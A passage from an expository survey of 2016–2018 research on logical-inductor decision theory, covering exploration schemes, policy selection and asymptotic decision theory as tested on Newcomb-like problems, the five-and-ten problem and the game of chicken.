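Another later proposal avoids Löb's theorem by having the agent reason about a substitute for itself. To value the 10, the agent considers the world with itself replaced by a version hard-wired to take the 10 in this situation. The proofs are then about a constant and don't refer back to the agent's search. Benson-Tilsen had noted in 2014 that evaluating substitute programs gives correct answers in worlds that respond only to the agent's action. The reason for not doing so was that UDT is meant for agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. A substitute is no longer such a copy, so the method behaves like causal decision theory. Its inventor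 acknowledged that it would defect against a program that cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on the program's cooperation.

Benson-Tilsen had two further reservations about the original rule: the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge, and nobody had shown that a UDT agent able to rewrite its code would choose to keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. Their version of the spurious proof problem is conditioning on an action of probability zero, and the natural equivalent of the rule is to take any such action. In the framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Epsilon exploration is a more robust probabilistic analogue.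 Commenters on Slepnev's 2011 post had already discussed adding a little randomness, but saw the difficulty that copies playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other would have to make the same random draws.

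## 2016 to 2018: random exploration with logical inductors, and where it fails

Logical inductors gave bounded agents a probability for each of their own possible actions, which proof search had not done. Epsilon exploration became the usual way to make those probabilities useful. Garrabrant's post on the obstacles to this approach explains why such an agent needs exploration and why exploration isn't enough. Most later proposals were attempts to repair the approach.

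### A bet that never comes due

Garrabrant's first obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is that untaken actions are not observable. A rich trader can therefore make the agent take the 5 note forever, instead of the 10 note, by keeping the agent's expected utility conditional on taking the 10 near 0. That expectation should be 1, since the agent's utility is a tenth of the note's value.

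It does so with conditional bets, which anyone can build from ordinary shares. Suppose the trader wants to bet, at a conditional price of 90 cents, that the utility is 0 if the agent takes the 10. It buys one share of "the agent takes the 10 and the utility is 0" and sells 0.9 shares of "the agent takes the 10". At that conditional price, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. The trades settle as follows.

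| What happens | Trader receives | Trader owes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes the 10, utility is 0 | $1 | $0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Agent takes the 10, utility is 1 | $0 | $0.90 | −$0.90 |

The third row would ruin the trader if it happened often enough, but the agent always takes the 5. (This assumes that the market learns each day's result before the next day. If results take longer, the trader can do the same thing on a sparser series of days.)

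A rival trader that knows the 10 is good can't profit from its knowledge, because its own bets on the 10 also yield nothing. So the false price can last forever in a market that meets the definition of a logical inductor. A commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who would keep the price of every action above some minimum. The reply was that the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the 10, not if the market expects that it might. The problem therefore goes beyond division by zero, because a conditional expectation can be well defined and still be wrong if nothing ever tests it.

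Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes an agent that runs a separate market for each action it could take. Every trader receives the action as an input and bets on what would follow from it. The agent then takes the action whose market gives the highest expected utility. It works out how much money each trader has by recomputing what its earlier versions did and settling the traders' bets about the actions those versions took.

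This design never divides by the probability of an action. But a trader that is accurate about the 5 and wrong about the 10 keeps its money as long as the agent takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen expected the design to produce spurious counterfactuals and offered it as a natural baseline.

### What epsilon exploration guarantees

Garrabrant's exploring agent adds two lines to the original one. Here P is the market's price, E is the expectation computed from its prices, and A is the agent's action:

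```
if P(A=5) < ε:                take the 5
if P(A=10) < ε:               take the 10
if E(U | A=5) > E(U | A=10):  take the 5
otherwise:                    take the 10
```

The randomness comes from the market's prices. If the price of "I take the 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the 10 every day, and a trader could get rich by buying shares at that price. So no efficient trader can reliably predict which days the agent will explore, and the rich trader eventually runs out of money.

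Garrabrant's post guarantees that the lower density of days on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε. Lower density is a weak notion of frequency, so if ε is 1%, the share of 5s to date must keep returning to about 1% but need not stay there. Garrabrant explained why in the discussion of a 2020 talk, *What would I do?*, using an agent that goes left whenever it gives "I go left" a probability below one half. Its share of lefts must come arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, but in between, the agent may go left for enormous unbroken runs. The same holds on any easily computed subset of the days. The exploring agent's average therefore keeps returning to $9.95 a round, but it could be much lower after any particular number of rounds.

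A questioner at the talk called the exploration clause "awful". Garrabrant agreed but said it seemed to be the best option available against spurious counterfactuals.

### Exploring less and less

An agent that takes the wrong note on 1% of days forever keeps losing money, so it's natural to let ε shrink over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how quickly it can shrink. The agent must explore enough in total to bankrupt any trader that keeps betting against a good action, but rarely enough in the long run that the loss fades away.

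Exploring with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n is too little. The probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore about once in all of time, and a rich enough trader survives that. A probability of 1/n can also be too little, even though it approaches zero slowly enough that the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If the trader bets only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of exploration on those days again add up to 1. The agent may then take the wrong note on every one of those days, which is a serious problem if they are the important ones.

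In the discussion of *What would I do?*, Garrabrant described a worse case, in which the agent never explores on the chosen days. A second trader keeps the price of the untaken action just above the exploration threshold. The shares it buys turn out to be worthless, but the thresholds shrink so quickly that its total losses are finite.

The remedy is to explore often enough on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Traders are efficient programs, so it is enough to cover the efficiently computable sets. Give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

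sum of p(X)/k over every set X that contains n, where n is the kth member of X.

For example, if the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores with probability at least 0.01 on the first of those days, 0.005 on the second and 0.0033 on the third. These probabilities have no finite sum, so betting against a good action on those days is eventually ruinous. The overall probability of exploring still approaches zero.

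*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out that the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often fails if the market is slow to learn whether the agent explored. The proof says that if the agent explored only finitely often, a trader could sell shares in "the agent explores today", pay out only finitely many times and make unlimited money. But when the market learns slowly, a trader that sells every day builds up unsettled debts without limit, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't count profits made at unlimited risk. A trader that waits for each sale to settle makes so few sales that its total income may be finite.

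A later update to the post withdrew most of the worry. It is enough to have some efficiently computable subset of the days in which each day's result arrives by roughly the next day in the subset. The scheme gives that subset its own weight, so the agent explores infinitely often on it.

*Musings on Exploration* (2018) emphasizes that rare exploration also makes an agent's estimates less reliable at any given stage. The agent estimates a conditional expectation by dividing by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if the agent takes the action half the time, but 0.1 if it takes the action once in a hundred rounds. Density-zero exploration also doesn't protect the agent from traps, because the agent still tries every action eventually.

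### When others predict the agent

A larger problem is that an exploratory action can have different consequences from the same action taken habitually, particularly when someone is predicting the agent. This problem remains however often the agent explores.

Garrabrant's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent receives

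A + 100 × P(A=5),

which is the value of the note it takes plus 100 times the market's price that day for "I take the 5". Suppose ε is 1%. The payoffs then depend on the agent's habit:

| Habit | P(A=5) | Payoff for the 5 | Payoff for the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |
| Almost always takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 earns 104 on most days, while one that usually takes the 10 earns 11. But under either habit, taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5. An agent that starts out taking the 5 sees that it earns more on the occasional days when it takes the 10, so it switches. The price of "I take the 5" falls to 0.01, and the large reward disappears. The agent then concludes from accurate records that taking the 5 is worth 6.

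The market can't predict which days are exploratory, so its price on those days is the same as on any other. The agent can look up that price before it acts, and its action doesn't change the price. If the predictor could foresee exploration, taking the 5 on an exploratory day would yield 105 and taking the 10 would yield only 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. Exploration therefore goes wrong when the predictor can anticipate the agent's usual behavior but not its random draws.

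The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. As before, the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent expects cooperation and cooperates too. The opponent doesn't predict an exploratory defection, so the agent earns 3 instead of 2 when it explores, and it learns to defect. As the opponent learns this, it defects more often, until both earn 1. The agent never connects the decline with its own switch to defecting, because in each round the opponent's move is independent of whether the agent explores.

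### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher described what is now called Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem that Nesov had hoped to solve. In this version, the agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor. The extra computing power seems to harm the agent, because the agent takes both boxes once it knows what they contain, and the predictor foresees this.

Slepnev modeled the problem formally in 2011, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through it for agents that search for proofs. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. The agent uses only Peano Arithmetic, but it searches from the best outcome down with no limit on proof length.

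The predictor's search is finite, so Peano Arithmetic can trace it and prove whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it takes both. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes both again. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the two swap proof systems and length limits, the agent can no longer simulate the predictor but can prove that its predictions are sound. The agent then takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

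For logical inductors, the difference in axioms matters less, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. What remains is a difference in running time. In Nisan Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), the agent acts on the prices of day n and the predictor uses those of day n − 1. The payoff is

$1,000,000 × (the predictor's probability of one-boxing) + $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes.

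Ideally, the agent would always take one box and the predictor would be nearly certain of it. But suppose the agent explores on 1% of rounds and the predictor can't tell which. One-boxing then earns $990,000, while two-boxing on an exploration round earns $991,000, so the agent switches to two-boxing. The predictor's probability of one-boxing falls to 1%, and the agent's earnings fall to $11,000. One-boxing now earns $10,000, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

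This agent follows EDT, which recommends one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem because the choice is evidence about the prediction. But the agent learns about the alternative from rounds in which it explores, and on those rounds its choice is independent of the prediction. It therefore behaves as if it followed CDT.

A comment on Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) describes both exploration and the chicken rule as cutting every link they can between an agent's action and whatever predicts it. This helps in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, because a player whose opponent can guess the next move will lose. But exploration also cuts links that are useful to the agent, such as a partner's ability to predict that it will cooperate.

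### Exploring where others can see

If the problem is that exploration is unpredictable, the most direct fix is to make it predictable. Demski proposed that the agent still try actions that don't look best, but use a pseudorandom sequence simple enough for others to predict. In Garrabrant's example, the market would then predict an exploratory 5, and the agent would learn that taking 5 yields about 105 when the market predicts it.

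The agent's own inductor can predict the exploration too, which brings back the original problem. On a day when the agent knows it will take the 5, its probability of taking the 10 is close to zero, and nothing ensures that its conditional expectation for the 10 is accurate.

A predictor may also prevent an experiment that it can foresee. *Stuck Exploration* considers an agent that reaches a town only if a predictor expects it to pay there. If the agent plans to explore by not paying on its next visit, the predictor foresees this, so the agent never reaches town and the experiment stays pending forever. Tying exploration to the date instead of the next visit gets the agent unstuck. But the agent then reaches town only on dates when it is due to pay, so it still never observes what happens if it doesn't.

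In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that predictably cooperates gives the other a reason to defect, so exploring single actions predictably would probably teach the agent to defect. Demski proposed exploring policies instead, which are rules that choose an action based on the agent's beliefs. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent that sees the agent trying NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, because doing so makes NicerBot more likely to cooperate. The agent might then learn that NicerBot gets good results and keep using it.

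Demski objected that the existing agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot, whether they used EDT or CDT. A cleverer opponent might also defect on purpose until the agent tried a policy that cooperated even more, in effect training the agent by choosing which of its experiments to reward.

### Borrowing beliefs from an earlier stage

A logical inductor's prices improve as it runs, so later prices reflect facts that earlier prices don't. Stiennon used this to make exploration unpredictable from the agent's beliefs about alternatives but predictable to everyone else. An early stage k of the market determines whether the agent explores, and by day n − 1 the predictor has had time to work out the result. When the agent's latest prices make an action very unlikely, the agent uses stage k's expectation for an exploratory round with that action instead of its own conditional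 expectation.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the inductor's beliefs at stage k leave open whether the agent will explore, but they imply that the predictor will find out. The expected payoff of exploratory two-boxing is therefore about $1,000, compared with roughly $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

This repair makes the agent judge its alternatives with outdated knowledge. To show the harm, Stiennon added a sentence X that works like a fair coin. The predictor can't tell whether X is true, but the agent knows by the time it acts. If X is true, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000,000. The agent should therefore take both boxes if X is true and one box if it is false. If the predictor knows that the agent follows this policy, it gives one-boxing a probability of one half.

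When X is false, one-boxing earns $500,000. The agent estimates the value of two-boxing using the probabilities from stage k, when X is still uncertain. These give an expected payoff of $0 from the predictor, $1,000 from the second box, and half of the extra million, for a total of $501,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes when X is false, which contradicts the assumption that it takes one.

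The agent can avoid this by using stage k to make a narrower estimate of what two-boxing would earn on an exploratory round when X is false. That estimate is $1,000, so the agent correctly takes one box. When X is true, it expects $1,501,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, so it takes both.

This works if X is unrelated to the action on exploratory rounds. Otherwise, what the agent knows about X can reveal what it knows about its action, and the early stage's useful ignorance is lost. Stiennon therefore looked for a substitute variable Y that carries as much information as possible about X while remaining independent of the action. The title refers to differential privacy, the study of how to release information about a data set without exposing private facts. Here, the private fact is the agent's own action. The probability of an outcome φ, if the agent were to take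 action a, is then

sum over all y of P_k(φ | a, explore, Y = y) × P_n(Y = y | explore).

The early stage supplies the link between actions and outcomes, and the late stage supplies up-to-date facts that don't give the action away.

Stiennon stated a theorem that, for a broad class of problems with weaker predictors, some logical inductor makes such an agent do nearly as well as any fixed action in the long run. According to a comment added later, this "doesn't quite work", because the construction made Y as informative as possible about X given the action, when Y needed to be informative on its own.

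For example, let X be a fair coin unrelated to the action, and let Y be "X is true exactly when the agent takes both boxes". If the agent is equally likely to take either option when it explores, Y is independent of the action. Y and the action together also determine X, so Y passes the faulty test. But changing the action while holding Y fixed flips X, so an agent using this Y would think that its choice of boxes controlled the coin.

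Stiennon also conceded that much depends on choosing the right X, and that someone has to supply a good value of k. The proof sketch obtains its well-behaved inductor by adding a trader with a large budget that always bids up the price of the best action. Garrabrant used the same device to keep an agent choosing the 5. Both arguments show that an inductor with the described behavior exists, but they don't establish how a typical one would behave.

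### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) combines early exploration with exploration over policies. The agent first runs its inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n), such as log n. It uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy, a program that takes the full market of day n as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the market to day n and does whatever the policy prescribes. The agent still explores, but it does so at the early stage and over policies. It can therefore use the late, well-informed market to determine its action, but not to choose its policy.

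In Agent Simulates Predictor, this works if the predictor has enough time to reproduce the early choice. The early market learns that the predictor responds to whichever policy it selects, so it selects one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the early market can do slightly better with a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time. Demski preferred this to average decision theory, an earlier proposal that relies on arbitrarily placing the decision problem in a sequence of such problems.

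Policy selection also handles Garrabrant's second obstacle, in which an agent knows a secret bit b that a powerful predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent receives a bonus of 100 provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b is 0. An agent that decides after seeing b always takes the 10 and earns only that. When b is 0 the bonus isn't available, and when b is 1 the agent can no longer change what it would have done if b were 0. A policy of taking the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1 earns 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. An agent that selects its policy using an early market, whose prices don't yet reflect b, will choose that policy.

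The list of candidate policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too quickly. If the list had too many poorly understood policies, the one with the highest estimate would usually be one the market had overestimated. Demski argued that traders would correct this by betting against all the top-rated policies, as long as the list grew slowly enough for them to find those policies in time.

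Demski nevertheless called the method a "dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The early market used to choose the policy must have run long enough to give sensible probabilities, but not so long that it reflects information the agent is better off without. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the early market reaches day 30 only when the full market is at about day one billion. A faster-growing f would make the choices better informed, but might also let that unwanted information influence them.

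One of Demski's own examples shows how easily that can happen. A designer runs an agent only if he predicts that it will plant flowers. Planting lowers the agent's utility but is better for it than never existing. Policy selection gets the agent to plant them if the early market has not yet determined that the agent exists. If axioms or sense data already settle that question, the early market's estimates reflect only the loss from planting.

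The trick also has no obvious counterpart for proof-searching agents. In the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considered an agent that tries to stop its search early so that the predictor can prove what the agent does. When it stopped, the agent would have to prove both that it was still early enough and that the predictor's proofs could be trusted. Demski thought that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length made it very unlikely that any such moment exists. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust the predictor, so it probably does have a moment when it can stop early enough.

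Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge, where crossing a bridge is safe unless the agent does it as exploration. Demski sketches an argument that, however slowly f grows, the early market eventually becomes strong enough to find a proof that leads the agent never to cross.

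## 2017 to 2018: asymptotic decision theory

Exploration gives an agent evidence about an action by making the agent take it. In asymptotic decision theory (ADT), the agent instead chooses among models of its environment, each written as a function from actions to payoffs. The agent can calculate what such a function returns for the 10 note even if it always takes the 5, because the result is a mathematical fact. It still has to learn which function describes its environment.

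Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) dates from late 2016, some months after the exploring agents built on logical inductors. Alex Appel restated it in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) and showed there that one of the original paper's two theorems is false.

### How the agent chooses

An embedder is a model of the environment into which different agents can be plugged. In Appel's version, it is a randomized function that takes the day's action and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. An embedder contains its own counterfactuals. For Newcomb's problem, one embedder might use the action only as the agent's choice of boxes, while another also uses it as the input to the prediction. The two can return the same payoff for the action the agent takes but different payoffs for the action it doesn't take.

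Each embedder E has an argmax agent, am(E), with a short list of strategies, such as "always take the 5" and "always take the 10". Every day, am(E) uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility E would give each strategy, then follows the one with the highest estimate. It relies on estimates because E may contain a predictor or another player, so E may not finish running before the choice is due.

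ADT works with a finite list of embedders. Let V be the inductor's expected value, U the utility the agent really gets that day, and δ a tolerance that shrinks towards 0 over time:

```
def ADT():
    for each embedder E:
        score[E] = V( E(am(E)) )
        if V( E(ADT) ) and V(U) differ by δ or more:
            score[E] = 0
    E = the embedder with the highest score
    return the action of am(E)
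```

The test in the middle, the reality filter, plugs the agent's own action into the embedder and compares the result with the true environment. Among the embedders that pass, the agent picks the one in which an argmax agent could do best, and does what that argmax agent does.

The filter works only if the inductor learns each day's utility by the next day. Appel proved that if the environment consists of running E on the agent's action with random bits, V(E(ADT)) and V(U) converge to each other. If they stayed apart, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, because the randomness would average out. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so a tolerance that shrinks too quickly could reject the true embedder.

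### Why it needs no random actions

Suppose an ADT agent in the five-and-ten problem has been taking the $5 note. It has two embedders, one in which the $10 note is worthless and one in which both notes are good. Both predict the $5 it has been receiving, so both pass the filter. The best available payoff is $5 in the first embedder and $10 in the second, so the agent acts on the second and takes the $10 note. It receives $10. The first embedder predicts $0 for that action, so it fails the filter, and the agent keeps taking the $10 note.

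Garrabrant's rich trader, which relied on refunds whenever the agent took the 5, also loses its influence. A bet on what an embedder returns for the 10 is unconditional, so it settles once someone has computed the function or sampled it often enough. The trader then loses money on its wrong bets every day, even though the agent never takes the 10.

Optimism does lead the agent to test actions. If a third embedder is added in which the 5 pays $20, the agent will take the 5 because of it and receive $5, and the embedder will fail the filter. But when the agent goes back to the 10, the embedder passes again, because it is right about the 10. If p is the market's probability that the agent takes the 5, the embedder overestimates the agent's payoff by $15 × p, so it passes only while p is below δ/15. The agent should therefore keep returning to the 5 at a rate that falls toward zero as δ shrinks.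 However, the agent only tests actions that some embedder passing the filter recommends. This testing offers no protection against traps, because an embedder that wrongly gives a fatal action the highest payoff can lead the agent to take that action before the filter rejects the embedder.

### One-boxing when the agent simulates the predictor

ADT can also take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor, where exploring agents learn to take both. In Appel's version, which has the same payoffs as Stiennon's, the embedder treated as the true one replaces the agent with a strategy both in the game and in what the predictor sees. "Always take one box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000. The argmax agent copies the one-boxing strategy, the inductor learns that it does, and the embedder's score rises to $1,000,000. If the ADT agent comes to use this embedder, it takes one box every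 time and earns $1,000,000.

That condition matters because another embedder fits the same records. This one changes only the agent's own move and leaves the prediction as it is. Its argmax agent takes both boxes, for a payoff of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, where p is the probability of one-boxing that both the market and the predictor have learned. That payoff exceeds $1,000,000 when p is above 0.999, so the agent takes both boxes above that threshold and one box below it. As a result, p settles at 0.999 and the agent earns an average of $999,001. The agent loses only $999 a round here by including the second embedder, but the same conflict between two accurate embedders loses it more in other games.

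Appel was 90% confident that ADT would win at two other problems involving predictors. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues the agent from the desert only if he predicts that it will pay him later. The other is XOR blackmail, in which a predictor demands money if either a disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. The agent should refuse, since paying has no effect on the disaster.

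### Where optimism and late decisions fail

The agent's list of embedders has to be finite. Suppose instead that the list is endless and numbered from 0, and that the agent has a button. In embedder n, the button gives an electric shock the first n times the agent presses it and then a reward of 1 forever. In the true environment, it always gives a shock. After k shocks, the agent has ruled out embedders 0 to k − 1, but in embedder k the next press gives the reward. There is always such an embedder left, so the agent never stops pressing.

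A commenter suggested a complexity penalty for embedders, like those in some algorithms for choosing among infinitely many slot machines. The agent would then give up after some number of shocks, even if the button would have started giving rewards a little later. The size of the penalty would therefore determine how many shocks the agent would accept for a possible reward.

ADT also treats each day's choice separately, so it cannot plan a sequence of actions, such as accepting a loss today to be in a better position tomorrow. Such sequences are common in general environments.

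An ADT agent also does not pay in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. But an ADT agent evaluates its embedders using all the information available to the market, which by then includes the result of the toss, so on tails it treats paying as a loss of $100.

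One of ADT's inventors suggested using a small amount of computation to choose which agent to imitate, before the coin's outcome is known, and then running that agent with a large amount. The inventor conceded that nothing determines how much smaller the first amount should be. The proposal is close to Demski's policy selection, which *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* presents as a way to recover what people had hoped to get from ADT, using the early market instead of the embedder. An agent using policy selection pays in counterfactual mugging whenever the coin is too hard for the early market to compute, but it still relies on the exploration that ADT was supposed to remove.

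### The charge that it crashes into itself

Researchers set ADT aside for about a year because of an argument about the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. With Appel's payoffs, a driver who swerves gets 0.8, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if they crash. Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) considered one ADT agent playing against another, with three embedders to choose from.

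| Embedder | What the other driver is |
|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy as the one plugged in |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that knows which strategy it is facing |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that thinks it is facing an ADT agent, whatever it is really facing |

In the spoofer, a strategy of always going straight does very well, because the other driver predicts this and learns to swerve. Demski argued that the spoofer also passes the reality filter, since plugging in the ADT agent itself gives back the true game. The spoofer offers the highest payoff of the three, so the agent uses it and goes straight. The other driver reasons the same way, so each acts as if it moved first, and they crash.

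Appel traced the mistake to the word "ADT". The other driver in the spoofer has only one embedder, because it optimizes against the single strategy plugged in, while the other driver in the real game has all three. If the agent settled on going straight, it would actually get 0, but the spoofer would return 1, because its other driver would swerve against an agent that goes straight. The spoofer would therefore fail the filter. Both remaining embedders recommend swerving, so the agent would swerve, contradicting the assumption that it goes straight.

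The correction depends on what an embedder can respond to. In the comments, one of the inventors described a spoofer that looks at the plugged-in program itself. Its other driver swerves if the program is a simple one that always goes straight, but is the real driver if the program is the ADT agent, even if that agent also always goes straight. This spoofer provably returns the true utility for the ADT agent, so it always passes the filter, and the agent crashes. The original paper excluded such embedders with a continuity condition, under which agents whose actions become the same must get the same payoffs in the long run. Appel and the inventor agreed that the outcome depends on whether ADT can consider embedders that break this condition.

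Demski had blamed the filter for checking the wrong thing, arguing that an embedder should match reality when given the strategy it recommends, as well as when given the agent. Demski suspected that such a filter would turn ADT back into something like the earlier logical inductor agents, which judge an action by what they expect if they take it, and that ADT would then no longer solve Agent Simulates Predictor.

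### The evil problem

The original paper's second theorem concerned dominance. An agent a dominates an agent b on an embedder E if, in the long run, b does no better than a on average:

limsup as t → ∞ of (1/t) × sum from i = 1 to t of [E_i(b) − E_i(a)] ≤ 0

Here E_i(a) is the reward E gives for a's action on day i. The dominant agent may lose a lot while it is learning, as long as its average loss per day shrinks to zero. According to the theorem, an argmax agent dominates every strategy on its list if the problem is fair.

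A proviso like this is necessary because any decision theory loses to an opponent that punishes agents for using it. The original paper counted a problem as fair if agents that take the same action get the same result, regardless of how they chose the action. The forum user drnickbone devised a problem that meets this definition but still singles out one agent.

There are two boxes, and the agent takes one. A perfect predictor works out which box the argmax agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and the agent values the box itself at $10. Let s be the market's probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box. Then

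value of "always take the blank box" = $1,000 × s

value of "always take the shiny box" = $10 + $1,000 × (1 − s)

The agent takes the blank box when s is above 0.505, because that box then looks better, and the shiny one when s is below 0.505. As with sentences about their own price, s converges to 0.505, and both strategies are then worth $505. But the predictor knows what the agent will do each day, so the agent never finds the $1,000. It gets a $10 box 50.5% of the time, an average of $5.05.

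The agent's estimates are accurate. Whenever it took the shiny box, the blank one did contain $1,000, and the agent can confirm this afterwards by running the embedder. Yet a program that always took the blank box would have earned $505 a round, a hundred times what the agent earned. The problem is that the predictor's behavior depends on the agent's own choice but not on any of the constant strategies the agent compares. Any theory that treats the environment as a function and substitutes actions into it has this weakness.

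Appel's evil problem doesn't quite fit the original setting, where agents could return a probability distribution over actions and the theorem concerned the limit of a smoothed argmax as its smoothing parameter went to 0. No computable embedder is guaranteed to be able to contain that limit, so it can't include a predictor that works out what the finished agent does. A more ordinary game refutes the theorem in its original form. The agent has to make the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always playing left and always playing right each earn 1. The smoothed argmax gives equal weight to strategies of equal value, so it plays each with probability one half. The two moves then match only half the time, and the agent earns 0.5.

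Both examples work because the proof relied on an unstated assumption that strategies with equal payoffs also behave the same way. From this it concluded that a mixture of them would earn the same payoff too. One of the inventors accepted that this was an error but left open whether a similar theorem might hold. Even if the original theorem had been true, it would not have applied to most games, or even to predicting a sequence of bits, because it required every strategy to converge to a single distribution and every embedder to converge to a single payoff.

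### Problems without regret

Appel proposed another definition of fairness. An embedder E is regret-free if, for every embedder F,

liminf as t → ∞ of [V(E(am(E))) − V(E(am(F)))] ≥ 0.

In words, an agent that optimizes for E never expects to do worse in E than an agent that optimizes for some other world. For any strategy on the list, some F rewards exactly that strategy, so in a regret-free embedder the argmax agent expects to do at least as well as every strategy on the list.

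The evil problem fails this test. An agent that wrongly believes blank boxes are always worth more would take the blank box every day and earn $505, because the predictor would not target an agent optimizing for the wrong world. If the embedder is changed so that the predictor targets whichever agent is choosing, the blank box always yields $0 and the shiny box $10. The argmax agent then takes the shiny box and has no regret, since every other decision theory faces the same two payoffs.

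This definition is tied to argmax agents. It allows environments that penalize agents for using some other decision theory. If each agent could use a version of the definition relative to itself, almost any game that a very simple agent lost could count as unfair.

With this definition, Appel conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT dominates am(E) for every E that keeps passing the reality filter. Part of the argument works. Suppose another embedder F predictably scores higher than the true embedder E by ε. A trader can then buy a share of E(am(F)) and sell a share of F(am(F)). Because E is regret-free, E(am(F)) costs no more than E(am(E)), so the trader gains at least ε. The trader also buys F(ADT) and sells E(ADT), which cost about the same because both embedders pass the filter. The agent uses F and so acts exactly as am(F) does, so the four shares cancel and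 the trader keeps ε without risk, which can't continue forever in a logical inductor.

The argument needs someone to be able to predict which embedder the agent will use. In chicken, nobody can. Give the agent a third option of swerving with probability 90%, using a random number generator in the environment. In the copy embedder both drivers then do this independently, and each gets

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81,

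which is the best that two drivers using the same strategy can do. In the delusion embedder, the agent's move changes but the other driver's doesn't. If the agent reliably used the copy embedder, the other driver would swerve 90% of the time, and the delusion embedder would return 0.9 for going straight. The agent would switch to it. If the agent reliably used the delusion embedder, the probability of swerving would settle at 0.8, where both moves are worth 0.8, and the copy embedder's 0.81 would win it back.

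The agent ends up using the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. The other driver then swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so both embedders have a score of 0.81. But the two drivers are the same program and use the same embedder on any given day, so on one day in ten both go straight and crash. The average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.8 they would get by swerving every day.

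In September 2018, Appel could not prove the conjecture that the delusion embedder is regret-free. A month later, the follow-up *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) gave the game of chicken as a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. So ADT does crash when it plays against itself, though on a tenth of days and for a different reason than Demski gave.

### When conditional and counterfactual expectations agree

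The delusion embedder gives two different answers about going straight. If the agent plugs in the move, the result is 0.81. If it plugs in itself and supposes that it is using the delusion embedder, the other driver is doing the same and the result is 0. These are a counterfactual and a conditional expectation, cdt and edt, and here edt is the accurate one. Using edt for everything would bring back the rich trader, who could push down the conditional value of any embedder the agent didn't use. Appel's solution was to require the two to agree, but only in proportion to how likely the agent is to use the embedder:

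P(ADT uses E) × |V(E(am(E))) − V(E(ADT) | ADT uses E)| < δ

If the agent almost never uses E, its estimate of E's conditional value may be nonsense, but the error is harmless because it is multiplied by the small probability of using E. The delusion embedder fails in the pattern above because 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 eventually exceeds δ. The agent can still use this embedder, but only more and more rarely.

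Appel also tightened the reality filter, so that an embedder must match the true environment separately for each embedder the agent might be using, again weighted by probability. With both filters, a version of the conjecture can be proved. The agent's average shortfall against a true embedder's argmax agent goes to zero if that embedder is on the list and passes both filters in the long run, and if the market's estimates of the utility and of the argmax agent's payoff become accurate on average.

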